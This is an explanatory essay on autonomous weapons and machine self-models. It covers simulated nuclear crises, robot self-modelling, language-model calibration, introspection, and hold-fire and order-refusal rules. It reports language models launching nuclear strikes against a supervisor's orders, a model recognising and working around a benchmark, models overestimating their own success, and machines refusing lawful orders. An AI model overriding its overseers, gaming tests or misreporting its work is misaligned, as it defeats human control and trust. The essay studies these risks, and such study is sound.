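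The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that a flash war could develop even faster than a flash crash because battlefields are less orderly than regulated markets. Disorder makes machines' reactions harder to predict, but physical weapons are slower than electronic trades. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, and it can fire only if it still has ammunition. The danger is therefore greatest where opposing weapons are already within range of each other, as on a tense border or between patrolling ships. No known war has started this way, so the argument that one could rests on an analogy with flash crashes. The analogy is strong enough to justify keeping such weapons apart in a crisis, although Scharre suspected that governments would most want to send them during a crisis, because they put no crew at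 risk.

### Language models in simulated crises

In a flash war, weapons escalate by following fixed rules. Commanders could also escalate on the advice of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers have tested this by having models play national leaders or their advisers in invented crises.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4, the roles of military and foreign-policy decision-makers. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

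In February 2026, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported a more elaborate experiment, which matched GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose what to do, without seeing the other side's choice. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent one and told only that side.

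The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. They never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a drastic but more limited step, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Those two games show how an accident can become a catastrophe after a side has escalated close to the maximum, but they are poor evidence that GPT-5.2 preferred total war.

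GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not be sure that time pressure caused the difference. Even so, a tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have thought the model fairly safe.

Payne calls the scenarios artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, so the 95% is not a forecast. The instructions also encouraged boldness. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning to a player that its opportunity might not come again. The tournament had no human players for comparison, though Payne cites a 2024 study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts facing the same US-China crisis.

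In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on a single decision, the last move of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent varied how well the country was doing and whether the prompt was in English, Japanese, French or Portuguese, and ran each combination thirty times. Launching always guaranteed victory. The prompt included the leaders' expectation that they would win but nothing about civilians.

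When the country was about to win anyway, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched every time with English prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. With Japanese prompts, Sonnet's rate fell to zero. An instruction to write out all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%.

Since launching was the winning move by design, the high launch rates mostly show that models pursue the goal in their instructions. Touchent had to present the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike. The instability is more worrying, because a staff that changed its supplier, its working language or a single line of the prompt could receive the opposite advice about whether to destroy a country, and might not know why.

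These experiments are relevant to decision-support systems, whose advice could increase the number of attacks that people order. None of them measures the risk of autonomous weapons, most of which run much simpler software. Developers have since released newer models, and results that vary this much between models are a poor guide to how the new ones would behave.

### A lower political cost of fighting

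Autonomous weapons might also make governments more willing to go to war. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that this could happen even if the weapons made no mistakes, and generously assumes that they obey the law of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. A government that sends machines still loses fewer of its own people and therefore less support at home, so the temptation to go to war grows as the weapons improve.

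If a strong state attacked a weak one with autonomous weapons, few of its own soldiers would die, so its voters would have less to protest about. Between states of similar strength, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more small clashes, any of which might grow into a larger war. They also expect that people who cannot reach an invader's soldiers will turn to terrorism or assassination. Under the formula, a government that halved the wrongful attacks in each war but fought three wars instead of one would make 50% more wrongful attacks in total.

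One objection is that this argument applies to anything that protects soldiers, including body armour, and few people would ban armour to make voters feel a war's losses. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do recommend that militaries keep a significant human presence on the battlefield, which amounts to leaving soldiers in danger to restrain politicians. Cheap autonomous weapons may also help a small country defend itself and so discourage an invasion. And when a border incident destroys only a machine, a government may find it easier not to retaliate.

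Machines might nevertheless make wars harder to end. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre called it an "ugly reality" that people will probably have to suffer and die before governments agree to stop. If so, battles fought only between machines would do little to end a war.

The argument is most convincing for a powerful democracy considering a war against a much weaker opponent, because its government depends on voters and its soldiers' deaths would be the main harm they notice. It is weaker for governments that can already ignore casualties. Simmons-Edler and colleagues support the argument with historical cases in which dominance in a new military technology brought more low-level conflict and terrorism. These cases make the effect plausible but don't show how large it would be.

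### The case that machines would kill more lawfully

Soldiers commit many of the worst acts in war because they panic, want revenge, or shoot first for fear of dying. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that machines could behave better because they do none of this. A robot can hold fire until there is no doubt, since nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. Dubber and Lazar recount that in 2009 Arkin proposed a software design meant to make weapons obey the law more reliably than human combatants do. The philosopher Erich Riesen has also defended autonomous weapons, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite him for the view that remote warfare saves lives.

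Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, observes that critics usually attack the idea of a machine killing people and do not answer this humanitarian claim directly. They should, because human soldiers have a bad record. Leveringhaus mentions Robert Bales, an American sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians, which an autonomous weapon would not decide to do.

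If soldiers attacked the wrong target 4% of the time and a machine did so 1% of the time, using the machine for 1,000 attacks would prevent thirty wrongful ones. Anyone who wanted to ban it would have to justify letting those victims die. This argument assumes that the number of attacks would stay about the same. If the machine's low cost led the military to make more than four times as many attacks, there would be more wrongful attacks than with soldiers.

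Some of the machine's supposed virtues also depend on its owners. A robot has no fear, but its programmers may have it shoot first because it is expensive or because losing it would lose the battle. Scharre notes that militaries might want a drone to defend itself when jamming cuts off its communications. A machine has no desire for revenge, but a commander can use it to take revenge. A commander who orders a massacre needs soldiers willing to carry it out, whereas a machine that recognises the targets will attack them. Autonomous weapons could therefore reduce crimes by soldiers but make it easier for commanders to commit them.

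Leveringhaus objects that no machine can accurately tell whether a person is a combatant, and that it is hard to see how one ever could. For this reason, he expected militaries to avoid weapons that hunt people. A Ukrainian developer's claim that drones searched for and killed Russian soldiers in 2024 suggests that this was too optimistic. His doubt about future machines also seems too strong, given how fast AI has improved. But the law requires a weapon to be good enough when someone uses it, and the computer aboard a cheap drone is far less capable than the best AI.

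A human error shows why the comparison is difficult. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when he was leading a platoon of American Rangers. They had been fighting for twenty hours, taken casualties and climbed to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following them and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and his men hit other Rangers. A bullet wounded one, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

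The case supports Arkin less than it first appears to. A machine would not have been exhausted or afraid, but Ramos doesn't blame panic for the mistake. All his sources agreed and were wrong, which resembles a common-mode failure among people. A machine that received the same reports and had authority to fire might have fired sooner. Ramos agrees that software which compared all the sensor reports and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake. That is an argument for giving a platoon leader a second opinion, which does not require letting the machine decide.

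Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in controlled airspace, where there is little they could misidentify. He rejects them for close combat on the ground. In a city, a child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge which it is from behaviour and context, and he argues that AI cannot replace this judgement however much data it has.

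The distinction is useful, but the Patriot made its mistakes in the sky. Dozens of batteries were watching airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the software mistook one of them for an incoming missile. The risk depends on how many harmless things resemble a target and whether a sensor can tell them apart, so it is lower in an empty stretch of ocean than in a busy shipping lane. In the street, even a clear image of the child may not show what the child intends.

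Soldiers get that wrong too, so the fact that the street is difficult does not prove that they would do better there than a machine. Researchers would need error rates for soldiers and machines in the same surroundings to settle the question, and neither Arkin's argument nor Ramos's experience provides them. Until a military has such figures for city streets, it has much more reason to trust an autonomous weapon against ships on an empty sea than against people in a town.

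## What it means for a machine to model itself

A self-model must be inside the machine, represent it, and affect what it does. A weapon's error rate describes the weapon but need not be recorded inside it. A serial number in a drone's memory represents the drone, but it is not a self-model because it has no effect on how the drone flies. A spring that returns a boat's rudder to the centre is not a self-model either, since it affects the boat's course without representing anything.

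A machine can model its body, its competence or its situation without modelling the other two, and researchers test for each differently.

### The body

Engineers usually write a robot's body model themselves, from the lengths of its parts and the way its joints turn. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that such a model may stop describing the robot accurately. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, has worked since at least 2006 on robots that learn their own body models. His first, shaped like a starfish, started with some of the laws of physics built in.

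His 2019 robot, an arm with four joints, started with no model of itself. It made about 1,000 random movements and recorded what happened, according to *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019). A neural network then learned from these records to predict where a given set of motor commands would put the arm. After less than 35 hours of training, the predictions were accurate to about four centimetres.

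The arm then had to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It always succeeded when it could correct its position between steps, and succeeded 44% of the time when it had to rely on the self-model alone. The 44% is a better measure of the self-model, because feedback lets a robot succeed with a mediocre one.

Lipson's team next replaced one part of the arm with a deformed one. Lipson explained in Quanta Magazine's interview *Curious About Consciousness?* that the arm's tip might then be 16 centimetres from where it should be, instead of the usual four, and that this gap reveals the damage. The arm relearned its shape with about a tenth of the movement it had originally needed and resumed its tasks with little loss of performance.

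The 2019 model predicted only limited aspects of the arm's movement. In 2022 the lab published a model of an arm's whole body. An earlier version of the paper, *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski et al., 2021), had described it. Five depth cameras watched the arm move at random. The model, a neural network, learned to calculate how far any point in space would be from the arm's surface for any set of joint angles. A distance of zero means the arm would touch the point.

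This is enough to plan a movement without trying it. To reach a ball, the software searches for joint angles that bring the distance at the ball's surface to zero. To avoid a block, it rejects any position in which the distance at the block's surface falls to zero. In 100 simulated tasks that required reaching past a block, the software found 95 paths it predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 of them did.

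Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) reported that the model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace and that the arm had learned it in about three hours. The three-hour figure looks too low, because the team recorded 7,888 positions of the real arm at around eight seconds each, which comes to more than seventeen hours.

The 2022 arm could also diagnose some faults. When the camera images did not match the predicted body, the software searched for the joint angles that best fit the images. After the researchers unplugged one motor, the best fit for that joint was always about 90 degrees, whatever the command, so the motor had to be broken. After they attached a plastic stick to the arm, all the joint angles matched the commands, so the shape had to have changed. Retraining on 50 new observations took about eight minutes. The method assumed that only one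 of these faults had occurred, but an explosion could easily break a motor and change the arm's shape at the same time.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, later replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. Their self-model takes up only 333 kilobytes. It detected a bent link and relearned the arm's shape.

Each of these arms was alone in front of the camera. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, gave a humanoid robot with 29 joints the harder problem of working out which of two visible bodies was its own. The software learned, without labels, which outline changed in step with the readings from the robot's joints, and picked the right body more than 99.5% of the time, even in simulations where the other body was an identical robot. Given the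 same scene and joint angles, GPT-5.5 picked correctly in 43% of cases beside a human and 62% beside another robot; guessing would score about 50%. A general-purpose model may therefore be unable to find its own body in a scene, even if it can describe the scene fluently.

The humanoid used the resulting self-model to touch a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. But the model covers only geometry, not gravity or balance, so the researchers had to hold the robot up while it copied a person's movements.

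These experiments also relied on a camera that watched the robot from outside, which a drone over a battlefield will not have. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found in *Robust Visual Embodiment* that even with such a camera, blur, image noise and cluttered backgrounds badly degraded existing methods, although cleaning up the images restored most of the performance. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes an approach that is more promising for a weapon because it needs no camera. The software simulates how a walking robot would move with various kinds of damage and compares the simulations with readings from the robot's own motion sensors.

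A machine can recover from damage without having a body self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) separates robots that first work out what has happened to their bodies from robots that simply find new commands that work. A robot of the second kind may walk again without representing its missing leg. A tester can tell the two kinds apart by asking for a prediction about a position that the robot has not tried since the damage. If nothing inside the machine can produce one, it has no body self-model.

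### Competence

Typical language models aren't built with a separate model of their own competence, so researchers ask them how likely they are to succeed at a task and compare the answers with the results. *AwarenessBench* (2026) asks models whether they could have answered a question correctly, and says this ability requires a model to have "a minimal self-model of its competence and uncertainty".

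A machine's estimates of its own chance of success can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Discrimination is how well it assigns higher confidence to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. A system that succeeds at 30% of its tasks and reports 30% confidence for every task is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its estimates to decide which tasks to give it. Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

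Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. The researchers then offered the models nine contracts in sequence, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. The models could do about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn about nothing on average.

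GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many contracts after repeated failures as before, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and made money, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. All the models chose roughly rationally given their estimated chances of success, so their bad decisions came mostly from bad estimates. For example, a model that estimates its chance of success at 73% expects to gain 46 cents from one of these contracts, but if its true chance is 35%, it will lose 30 cents on average.

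Those two percentages come from a study of longer tasks, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Three models attempted 100 difficult programming problems, then another copy of the same model inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
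| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Discrimination was also poor, between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates the models made before any attempt at the problem were slightly better, perhaps because seeing a plausible solution raises a model's confidence, but the difference could be due to chance. Asking the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so it did not help the model tell them apart.

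A second opinion from a different company's model would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction, before the work began, about whether a solution would pass or fail, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. This resembles a common-mode failure in the models' judgement of themselves.

Small models may overestimate their own abilities more than large ones. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a large model called GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on computer tasks by 13 to 15 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 to 41. That would be a problem for a cheap drone whose onboard computer can only run a small competence self-model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that extra reasoning had almost no effect on overconfidence, but more information about the task reduced it.

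Programming may be a poor guide to machines that act in the physical world, where an action can fail without an error message. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 household tasks in a simulator. In about half the runs, the researchers secretly made something go wrong, such as by making the simulated body drop an object. Late in the tasks, every model overestimated how much it had completed, by 10.6 to 22 percentage points.

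After one model's body dropped a piece of bread, the model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was lying in full view on the floor. Another model dropped a mop and was 99% confident that nothing relevant had changed. Models that make such mistakes track their intended actions more closely than their actual ones.

Still, every model tended to give higher confidence to its correct judgements than to its incorrect ones, though in the weakest case the score was only 0.53. Yang and colleagues then used past results to adjust each model's stated confidence, which improved calibration for all eight. A designer could do the same for a weapon, but would need records of its successes and failures in conditions like those it will meet.

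A machine lacks a competence self-model if its confidence is no higher on the tasks it can do than on those it cannot. Gemini 3 Pro came close to lacking one in Kaddour and colleagues' study. Its confidence before starting averaged 99%, which left almost no room for it to differ between easy problems and impossible ones.

### The situation

A language model can often describe what it is and how it would behave in a given situation. The description may be accurate without being specific to that model, because the model has learned a lot about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves* by changing who the question was about.

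One study measured how twelve AI systems behaved in nine sets of tests. One set recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The study then asked each model to predict its own behaviour and calculated the correlation between its predictions and what it had done, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.04 when the models predicted from a general description of the situation and 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions.

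But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar write that the models had "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model". The only consistent effect of asking a model about itself was that it reported less harmful behaviour than it attributed to AI agents in general. On some tests all the models behaved much alike, which left little individual behaviour to predict, but the self-reports were also poor on tests where the models differed a great deal.

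Introspection is a more direct test than self-prediction, which concerns outward behaviour, because the researcher changes something inside the model and asks whether the model has detected it. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, ran such a test on the company's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on ordinary text, and took the difference as a representation of "all caps". He then added this representation to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

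Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They sometimes reported it before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

Lindsey set four conditions for introspection. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and the model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier words. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just output the concept. He had only indirect evidence for the last condition, and he called the ability to introspect "highly unreliable".

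Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's sense of its own intentions can be real and easy to fool. He inserted the word "bread" into one of Claude's replies, where it made no sense, and Claude called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, Claude accepted the word as intended.

Critics suspect a simpler explanation, either that the models detect only that something is unusual or that the injection makes them more likely to answer yes. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of injected concepts and gave no false alarms, but it named the concept in only 3.3% of cases. This suggests that it detected something unusual without identifying it. The paper also found that injections did not make the models agree more often with unrelated false statements, which counts against a general bias towards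 yes.

It is also hard to show that a model cannot introspect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen-32B, when asked whether a concept had been injected, almost always said no, reporting only 0.3% of injections. After it read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A tester who asked only without the document would have missed the ability.

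For a military, the most important part of a machine's situation is probably whether it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

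These figures measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Some of the clues were also accidental, since every model judged records written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than records written by other systems. Sorting records becomes part of a situational self-model only when a system applies the judgement to itself and uses it to choose what to do.

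There is some evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a web research test called BrowseComp, guessed which test it was taking and found a way around it. In about 9% of the records from one safety test, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Li and colleagues regard the frequency of such remarks as a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without writing so.

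To show that a machine lacks a situational self-model, a tester would have to vary the cues that it is being tested and find that its answers and behaviour do not change. The results from Qwen-32B suggest that testers should repeat this with many different prompts before trusting the result.

### Self-awareness and consciousness

Lipson believes his robots are self-aware to a small degree. "A system that can simulate itself is to some degree self-aware," he told Quanta Magazine. In his view, the degree depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches, so "Where is my hand going to move?" is a simpler version of "Why am I here?" He called the 2022 arm's self-awareness "trivial compared to that of humans". He acknowledged that philosophers may reject the definition, but replied that his can at least be measured.

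The sceptics' best reply is that Lipson has measured something other than self-awareness. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, argues that self-awareness, apart from superficial cases, is the experience of being the one who thinks or perceives. An error of four centimetres does not show whether an arm experiences anything. Lipson's definition may also be broader than he wants. He compares his learned models with the ones that engineers write by hand, and a factory robot that plans its movements with a handwritten model simulates itself too. If that robot is slightly self-aware, the term does not distinguish Lipson's robots from earlier ones. The term "self-modelling" describes what his robots do and avoids the dispute over self-awareness.

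A system is conscious in this sense if it feels like something to be that system. A machine could represent its body, competence and situation in great detail and feel nothing, just as a building's control system can contain a plan of the building. Conversely, an animal might feel pain but have only a very poor model of itself.

Some theories connect self-models to consciousness. VanRullen mentions attention schema theory, in which consciousness requires an internal model of one's own attention, and higher-order theories, in which it requires representations of one's own mental states. If either is right, certain self-models could contribute to consciousness, and the introspection experiments would be more relevant than the robot arms. Other theories rule out consciousness in ordinary computers. Researchers have not settled the question, and Lindsey explicitly leaves it open for his own results.

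A machine's use of the word "I" is not evidence that it has a self-model or is conscious. Language models learn from text in which people constantly talk about themselves, and VanRullen notes that training encourages the models to do the same. Blandfort and Pawar's models could all fluently describe what they would do, but their descriptions barely predicted what they did. Lipson's robot arms, which don't use language, predict their own movements far better.

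### A missile, a drone and a strike planner

A simple homing missile steers towards a source of heat or radar signals and needs no representation of itself. Its autopilot might contain equations that predict how the missile will turn when its fins move. Those equations would be a body self-model, but an engineer wrote them and they stay the same when a fin bends. The missile has no competence self-model unless it estimates its own chance of hitting. It has no situational self-model either, and flies the same way on a test range as in a war.

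A drone that detects a damaged rotor may fly well enough without a self-model if its software merely speeds up the other rotors whenever the drone tilts. If the software calculates that the damaged rotor has lost half its thrust and predicts how sharply the drone can still turn, the drone has a body self-model. It would also need a competence self-model to determine that it can no longer reliably hit a moving vehicle. The confidence score from its camera software describes the object in the picture, so the score alone is not a competence self-model. It becomes a crude one only if the drone uses it to predict its own errors and the score is still reliable in the conditions where the drone is flying.

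A language-model agent that plans strikes has no body to model. It can estimate its plan's chance of success, though the programming studies suggest the estimate will be too high. It might also recognise that it is in an exercise from details such as invented place names or an implausibly tidy scenario. Of the three machines, it is the most likely to have a situational self-model.

A machine's self-model does not determine who selects the targets. The strike planner may have the most elaborate self-model of the three and still have no authority to fire, if officers make every decision. Autonomy and self-modelling therefore vary independently, and a military has to test for each separately.

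The published evidence on weapons already in use mostly concerns how they perceive the outside world. For example, the parts that investigators found in Russia's V2U and Molniya drones do not show whether the flight software also contains a model of the aircraft. The American military has funded research on self-models through its research agency DARPA, which helped pay for Lipson's 2019 and 2022 arms. Northrop Grumman, a weapons manufacturer, also helped fund the 2022 arm. Neither arm was a weapon, and the funding does not show that their methods have been used in one.

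## Whether a self-model makes an armed machine safer

A weapon that represents its own limits could take them into account. A drone that infers that a rotor is failing could report the damage and turn back while it still can. If its competence self-model shows that it often misidentifies vehicles in fog, it could hold fire in those conditions or send the image to an operator to decide. A weapon without a self-model attacks whatever its software labels a target, even in poor conditions.

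### When to hold fire

Suppose that a weapon has found a possible target, and that q is the probability that the target is lawful. A wrongful killing costs L, and letting a lawful target go costs M. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, because there is a 1 − q chance that the attack is wrongful. Holding fire has an expected cost of qM. The weapon should attack only if attacking costs no more than holding fire:

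(1 − q)L ≤ qM, or q ≥ L / (L + M)

If L is 99 and M is 1, the threshold is 0.99. A commander who thinks a wrongful killing is only nine times as bad as a missed target would set it at 0.9.

Arkin, the roboticist who argues that machines could fight more lawfully than soldiers, has a similar rule in his formal description of robot behaviour. According to lecture slides from Tufts University, the robot does not respond when its certainty about what it perceives is below a threshold. A competence self-model would also track how often the machine has been right at that level of certainty in similar conditions.

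The rule is only as reliable as the machine's confidence estimate. If the machine reports 0.99 but is right 90% of the time, 1,000 attacks will include 100 wrongful ones instead of 10. If a wrongful attack counts as 99 units of harm and a missed lawful target as 1, those attacks do 9,900 units of harm. Holding fire every time would have done 900. A machine that follows the rule perfectly with a bad estimate can therefore do eleven times as much harm as one that never fires.

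Handing the decision back to a person also has a drawback, mainly delay. If the delay adds a loss of 0.2 and the operator always answers correctly, the weapon should ask whenever attacking and holding fire each have an expected loss above 0.2. With the same L and M, this covers every q between 0.2 and 0.998, so the weapon would ask about nearly everything, including many targets that look clear. Real operators are also sometimes wrong and may respond badly when a machine reports doubt. If jamming prevents the weapon from asking, it has only its own estimate to use.

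### Why the estimate fails in combat

A weapon's confidence can become wrong even when its camera and software work exactly as they did in testing. Suppose the makers test it on 10,000 vehicles, half of them military. It reports 99% confidence that a vehicle is military for 4,950 of the military vehicles and 50 of the civilian ones, so its confidence is accurate. It then flies over a town with 10,000 vehicles, of which only 100 are military. At the same error rates, it reports 99% confidence for 99 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones, so half of these judgements are wrong.

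A designer could correct for this by programming the weapon with the share of the town's vehicles that are military. But nobody knows the figure precisely, and it changes as troops arrive and families flee.

Software can also give correct answers for the wrong reason. *How the risk of AI weapons could spiral out of control* (Bhardwaj, 2025) describes researchers who thought they had trained an algorithm to identify skin cancer, then discovered that it was using rulers in the pictures as a sign of cancer. A competence self-model trained on the same pictures would not have revealed the fault, because the algorithm usually classified them correctly. The self-model would have continued to predict high accuracy until someone tested the algorithm on a harmless mole beside a ruler.

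New surroundings often reveal such faults. The University of Melbourne's *Would you trust an AI Operative in the field?* gives the example of self-driving vehicles that could not navigate once there was snow on the road. Testers can foresee snow, but a weapon in war may encounter burning buildings, improvised armour and crowds moving in ways not found in its training data.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that AI depends on data and many opportunities for training, whereas war is rare, unpredictable and full of confusion. To be 95% sure that a weapon errs in no more than 1% of the attacks it is most confident about, testers need about 300 such attacks in a row without an error. They need another 300 for each kind of place where its reliability may differ.

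A long war weakens this argument, because an army that uses thousands of drones a month collects a lot of footage. But the footage often ends at impact and may never show who was in the vehicle. An engineer who doesn't know that cannot count the attack as right or wrong, and a mistaken attack that nobody recognizes as a mistake will make the weapon look better than it is.

Deception is harder to allow for than unfamiliar surroundings, because calibration is an average over the cases a weapon encounters, and an enemy can choose those cases. Once the enemy finds a pattern that reliably produces 99% confidence in a wrong answer, it can put that pattern on every decoy. Most decoys would only waste ammunition, but an enemy might also want the weapon to hit a bus in order to discredit the side using the weapon.

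If a weapon holds fire whenever its confidence in identifying a target is low, the enemy can also protect tanks by making them look strange. A commander whose drones keep returning with unused warheads will then be tempted to lower the confidence required to fire, which increases the danger to everything else that looks strange.

### Why the law is stricter than the formula

The formula allows firing at someone who is probably a civilian if the target is valuable enough. If L stays at 99 and M rises to 891, the threshold falls to 0.1. The law of war does not allow this, because a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, however valuable the target might be.

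The value of the target belongs in the separate test of proportionality, which applies even when there is no doubt that the target is lawful. The formula also treats q as fixed, although attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. A drone with fuel to spare may have to circle for another look even when the formula would already permit it to fire.

A military could still use the formula as an additional safeguard. People would first set a minimum value of q that applied however important the target was. The formula could then make the weapon more cautious than this minimum required, but never less.

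### A weapon that restricts itself after errors

A weapon could also learn from its own mistakes during a war. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* describes an "ethical adaptor" that he and Patrick Ulam designed for lethal robots. It uses a mathematical model from psychology to calculate a number that represents guilt. When an attack does more damage than expected, the number rises and the robot changes its behaviour to make a repeat less likely. If the number passes certain levels, the robot may temporarily lose the use of some weapons. The U.S. Army supported the research, which tested the adaptor only in simulation.

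The robot doesn't have to feel anything for this to work. The number is a crude self-model of the robot's competence because it represents how badly its attacks have gone and affects what it does next.

But a robot that compares the damage with what it expected will miss some of the worst errors. If the software mistakes a bus for a troop truck, expects to destroy one vehicle and does so, the damage matches the prediction and the number does not change. The robot would learn of the mistake only if a person told it. A loitering munition cannot learn from its attack, because the attack destroys it.

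One remedy is to keep a single count of errors for the whole fleet. Suppose that 100 identical drones each stop only after their own first known error. Together they could make 100 wrongful attacks before the last one stopped. If one known error stopped them all, there would be one wrongful attack, or a few if several drones fired at about the same time. But an enemy who tricked one drone into an obvious mistake would also ground the other 99.

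Arkin has been modest about what such designs can do. In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, he said it was "not possible" to give machines human moral reasoning soon. He preferred narrow uses where engineers can define the right action beforehand, such as guarding a perimeter, countering snipers and clearing rooms. Room clearing is a surprising choice because a room may contain civilians as well as a gunman.

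### Refusing orders

A machine that evaluated its orders might refuse to carry out a massacre, as some soldiers have. It would also refuse some lawful orders, and these would probably make up most of its refusals. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 orders are unlawful, and the machine refuses 90% of those and 5% of the lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse 9 unlawful ones and about 500 lawful ones. Fewer than 2% of its refusals would be justified, and its commanders would soon want a way to overrule it.

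Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2016), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, built a prototype adviser on responsibility for lethal autonomous systems and considered what happens if operators can override such a system. An override makes the machine usable, but a commander who intends a massacre will use the override, which removes the protection when it matters most. Requiring a second officer's consent and keeping a record would help, unless both officers intend the massacre.

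Refusing to attack is usually less dangerous than refusing to stop. A machine could therefore be allowed to refuse an order to attack but not an order to cease fire. However, if a ship's air-defence gun wrongly refuses to shoot at an incoming missile, the crew may die.

### Self-preservation

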